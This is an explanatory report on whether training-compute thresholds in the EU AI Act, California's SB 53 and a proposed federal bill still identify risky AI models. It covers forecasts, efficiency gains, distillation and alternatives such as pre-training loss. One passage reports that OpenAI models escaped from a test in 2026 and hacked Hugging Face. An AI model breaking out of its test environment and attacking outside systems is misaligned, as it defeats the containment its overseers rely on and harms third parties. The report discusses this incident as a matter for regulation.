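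The forecast has three scenarios. In the median one, past trends continue. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many more developers work near the frontier.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
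| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios depend partly on judgement. Epoch checked them against the forecasts of 13 of its staff and cut the median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion because the original figure would have required an unrealistic amount of electricity. The wide range for 2030 comes less from spending than from how many models developers release and how much those models vary in size. By then, 10^26 FLOP will be an ordinary size for a notable model.

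The true total for 2030 could be much higher than 235. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, count once. It also counts only notable models, and many models well below the frontier don't qualify. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch rated only 156 of them notable. As the frontier advances, the count will also leave out many models above 10^26 FLOP.

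In the short term, the forecast looks more likely to be too high than too low. Its median scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Kaplan's remarks about Claude suggest the real number is lower, though they concern only one company.

Kumar and Manning used Epoch's data with a different method. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would be used to train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the historical proportions. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Epoch's median scenario reaches about 80 models above 10^26 roughly a year earlier. That is close agreement for forecasts of this kind, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts used separate datasets.

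Their ranges are also probably too narrow. Erben and colleagues, who also used Epoch's data, projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026. Their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide for a regulator to plan staffing around. But none of the forecasts shows the number of models levelling off.

### More staff or a higher line

Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either prepare to handle hundreds of models or raise the threshold over time. This is a bigger problem for the EU than for the American states. The EU requires an assessment of each systemic-risk model, while the states' heaviest duties fall on a small number of high-revenue companies, however many models each releases.

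Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that it should be adjusted over time. But Bertuzzi reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had called for one.

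Raising the threshold once would not help for long. In Epoch's median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear only about a year after the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 by 2030. A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would include about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer planning a training run would not know exactly where the threshold would be when the run finished, because a rival's larger model could move it.

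## Is training compute still a good proxy for risk?

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so regulators use training compute as a proxy. This works only if more compute generally makes models more capable and more capable models are generally more dangerous. Capability was always only loosely related to risk, but most critics attack the link between compute and capability, where the evidence has changed a lot since governments chose their thresholds.

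In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for thresholds but concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Their evidence that compute tracks capability is scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's pre-training compute and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to mean higher capability. But a scaling law describes a particular model design and training method, and developers keep changing both.

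### Better algorithms need less compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. Over the three years since Executive Order 14110, the gain would be about 200-fold, so a capability that required 10^26 operations in late 2023 would now require about 5 × 10^23.

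That last figure is probably too low, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work like this, a small developer gains less from them than a leading company does.

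However, progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed loss figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency.

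If better pre-training algorithms were the only problem, lawmakers could update the threshold from time to time, though they would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that rising efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but that there would be reason to raise it if experience showed that the models it covers pose little danger. Cheaper computing also brings smaller companies into scope and makes oversight more expensive.

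A compute threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues wanted to pick out the most advanced models when they advised the European Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

### Some compute counts for more

Changes in how developers train models are harder to deal with. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind describe the problem in a 2025 article, *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers now get much of the improvement in their models from other methods.

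The article's main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high had extra training in reasoning and also took longer on each answer. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead, the scores would hardly have changed.

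A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, could therefore receive the same treatment and still be below the threshold. But the 10% figure is a best guess, and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from longer answers, which use inference compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its base model is known. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

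According to the article, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of total training compute. Once it does, it can't keep growing that fast, and further gains from reinforcement learning will take large amounts of compute that show up in the total. So this objection is strongest for the first generation of reasoning models and may weaken later.

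Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. In 2024 that was a reasonable simplification, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They knew, though, that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their advice is now outdated, and the EU and California were right to include post-training in their totals, but they still give every operation the same weight.

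Distilling a large model into a small one creates a bigger gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for today's largest models, a company could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 9 × 10^24, below both the American and European thresholds. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio may well not carry over. But distillation is now common, and Meta used it to train the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models.

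Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, fixes only part of the problem. The Chinese developer Moonshot used models to create whole training environments for Kimi K2, including the tasks, tools and marking schemes. It is not obvious how much of the compute used for that work should count toward Kimi K2's total.

Finally, tools can make a model more capable without further training. The article's examples are Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to files and software, and OpenAI's o3, which scored much better with tools than without. A company can add tools long after a regulator has classified the model.

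### More capable is not always more dangerous

Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully measure risk. Heim and Koessler note that risk also depends on how widely people use a model, how many people are willing and able to misuse it, and how well society can withstand an attack. A small model that specialises in biology may be more dangerous than a larger model, which is why Executive Order 14110 had a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

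Risk also depends on how carefully a company handles its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI models escaped from a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better isolation during testing could have made the same models less dangerous without changing their training compute. California's law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it.

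### The defence of compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised some of these objections in 2024, when she questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real problems but misjudged what thresholds are for. They argued that a threshold should only select models for regulators and developers to evaluate, and that the results should determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

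Compute has practical advantages for that purpose. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model.

Epoch and its Google DeepMind collaborators reach a similar conclusion. They expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models built with the most compute, so compute can still identify models that deserve scrutiny. But they warn that compute could become unreliable even for this purpose if the compute regulators count contributes a shrinking share of models' capabilities.

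The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an evaluation can clear them. But it doesn't address the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold may never get the evaluation that would have revealed the danger. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, though the Commission first has to find out about the model in some other way.

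### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave the best evidence so far that the American threshold misses important models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan saying that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that many used considerably less, and that Anthropic confirmed on social media that the figure includes post-training.

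Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above that threshold, and it probably has. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with higher compute totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. But a rival with equally good methods could build a model as capable as many of the 2026 Claude models without becoming a "frontier developer".

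Kaplan noted that public estimates of Claude's compute had typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series and has now cut that guess substantially. But outsiders can't correct their estimates properly because Anthropic published no totals for individual models. They also can't tell whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered all of the models Kaplan described.

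The disclosure also matters for international agreements, because some proposals would slow AI development by monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN argues that if leading models need so little compute, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Nesov is less worried. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26. They are right to focus on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need rather than how much a typical leading model uses.

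### Should the American line be lower?

California's legislators knew that their threshold might not last. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But the legislators also made the law harder to update by removing the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions by regulation. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists this among the changes they made to satisfy opponents, along with raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

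In November 2026, California published a review of its AI safety laws, prepared by its Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. If the standards applied to every company, the 10^26 threshold would matter much less. But they would also cover companies with a handful of employees, so legislators will probably want some kind of size test.

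Anthropic has proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. An early draft leaked in October 2026 and drew criticism. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill covered too much and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

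Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, arguing in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He argues that start-ups would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, and that large companies could more easily afford these safeguards.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. Even Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch, used about half of Sacks's figure. Anthropic did have an interest in making the disclosure, since it was already arguing for the lower threshold.

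Sacks is right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will reach smaller companies over time. A training run of that size now costs about $6 million, based on Clark's 2024 estimate and Epoch's median rate of price improvement, and the price will keep falling. But models trained with that much compute will also get better. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a start-up that uses 10^25 FLOP two years from now will get a model that would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. That model may be more capable than most of the models that worry legislators now, even if it is far behind the frontier.

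A revenue test would spare that start-up, and it would answer most of Sacks's objection if the law defined "large" as SB 53 does. But it would also exempt the start-up's model from the rules, no matter how dangerous the model was. Legislators have to decide whether sparing the start-up justifies that exemption, and they can't settle the question with better estimates of compute.

### What could replace compute?

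Any replacement for training compute has to be available early, because a regulator that learns about a model only after its release can't prevent harm during testing or theft of the weights before then. The main candidates differ a lot in how early they are available.

| Trigger | Before training starts | Before training ends | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned total | Running total | Final total |
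| Pre-training loss | Forecast only | Measured once pre-training is complete | No new information |
| Capability tests | Nothing direct | Results from unfinished versions | Full results |
| Company revenue or spending | Known | Known | Known |
| Number of users | Unknown | Unknown | Known after release |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. But testing an unfinished model can miss abilities that appear late in post-training, and testing the finished model comes too late to protect it during development. Heim and Koessler therefore rule out capability tests as a first filter and recommend them for the next stage. They take the same view of "effective compute", which adjusts the compute total for better algorithms. It tracks capability more closely than raw compute but is much harder to measure.

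Pre-training loss became a serious alternative to training compute in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred loss for this reason.

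However, loss leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

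GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 largely to reinforcement learning, but that gap is almost invisible in the loss figures. A compute total that includes post-training would at least reflect some of that reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objects to a limit on loss because developers can change their measured loss through their choice of training methods or test format, and because a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures.

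Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms under the limit, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, because they think slowing development is urgent and that a third party could supply a shared test. But their proposal is meant to slow the leading companies, and it would be little help to a regulator who needs to find unknown developers, because only the developer can measure a model's perplexity.

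Regulating companies avoids having to classify each model. A regulator can know a company's revenue or research spending before any training begins, and the same duties can cover distilled models, tools and systems that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measures would be better indicators of the danger inside a laboratory than any model's training compute. But a regulator would first have to know which laboratories to ask, and revenue is a poor guide because a new company can raise billions of dollars for chips before it sells anything.
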